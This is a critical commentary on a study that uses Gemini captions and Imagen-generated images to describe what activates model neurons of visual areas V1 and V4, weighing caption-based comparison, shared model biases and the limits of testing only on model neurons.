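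The drop at captioning is especially hard to interpret because it coincides with a change from an image model to a language model. DINOv3 may also have an advantage in V4, where the predicted activity comes from a vision network's features. The correlations are therefore reasonable evidence that the text agrees less well with neural activity than the images do, but they don't measure how much information is lost, so the fall from 0.52 to 0.36 doesn't mean that 31 per cent of the information disappears.

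A more direct test would be to give Gemini the captions of new images and ask which images activate the neuron, with and without the hypothesis. If Gemini could identify those images from the captions but not from the hypothesis alone, the summary would have lost information that the captions contained.

### The case for comparing captions

Lad and colleagues compare captions instead of images because, they argue, models that accept images are still poor at comparing many at once, especially when the shared feature is an angle or contour with no common name. They say such models also tend to focus on what an object is rather than its geometry. Language models, by contrast, are good at finding what a set of documents has in common. They add that a model working from captions is less likely to invent a similarity, because it has to base its answer on the captions.

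Captions address the first reason by turning comparison into a task that language models handle well. But captioning does not avoid the focus on objects, because Gemini still has to identify the angle or contour in each image, which the detailed instructions are meant to ensure. Working from captions also cannot correct details that Gemini hallucinated while captioning.

Lad and colleagues support these arguments with earlier research on the weaknesses of image models, but they did not test hypotheses that Gemini generated directly from the fifteen images. VisDiff's controlled comparison found little difference between the two approaches with capable models, but it included too few differences in position or geometry to settle the question for V1 and V4. The same 643 neurons would be a good test, because the rest of the pipeline could stay unchanged.

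### Limits of testing on model neurons

No monkey has seen the generated images. The same models that selected the exemplars also predict the responses to the new images, so an error in a model can affect both the selection and the test. If a model wrongly predicts that a neuron responds to glossy surfaces, the neuron's exemplars will be glossy, the hypothesis will include gloss, and the glossy images will pass the test. Lad and colleagues point out that experiments in living animals have confirmed predictions from similar models, and they call a direct test of their own images an essential next step.

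In the meantime, an easier check would be to run the generated pictures through independently trained models, which would catch errors peculiar to the original ones. Karantzas and colleagues tested their extreme images this way, using a completely different architecture for V4, and the images still ranked near the top or bottom.

Different models can still share biases. The exemplars come from ImageNet, the V4 model uses a network pretrained on photographs, and Gemini and Imagen probably learned from many similar images. All of them can easily detect, describe or draw a feature that is common in such photographs. Lad and colleagues argue that the random photographs partly control for this, since they go through the same model neurons. But neither Gemini nor Imagen is involved in that control, so it can't show how much those two contribute. Lad and colleagues suggest repeating the work with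 scientific or artistic images, and with neuron models built on different training data.

A picture can also pass the percentile thresholds while activating the neuron far less than any of the exemplars do. The top 5 per cent of 1.2 million images contains 60,000 images and the top 1 per cent contains 12,000, whereas the exemplars are the top fifteen. Lad and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose comparing the responses directly.

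Even a picture that matched the exemplars would reveal little about how a neuron responds to images between the two extremes. Karantzas and colleagues tried to predict V4 responses from how closely each image resembled a neuron's most and least activating images. This explained an average of 23 per cent of the variation in predicted activity for neurons below the skewness cutoff and 13 per cent for the others. Their similarity measure is imperfect, so a good description might predict responses better. Lad and colleagues did not run this test on their hypotheses.
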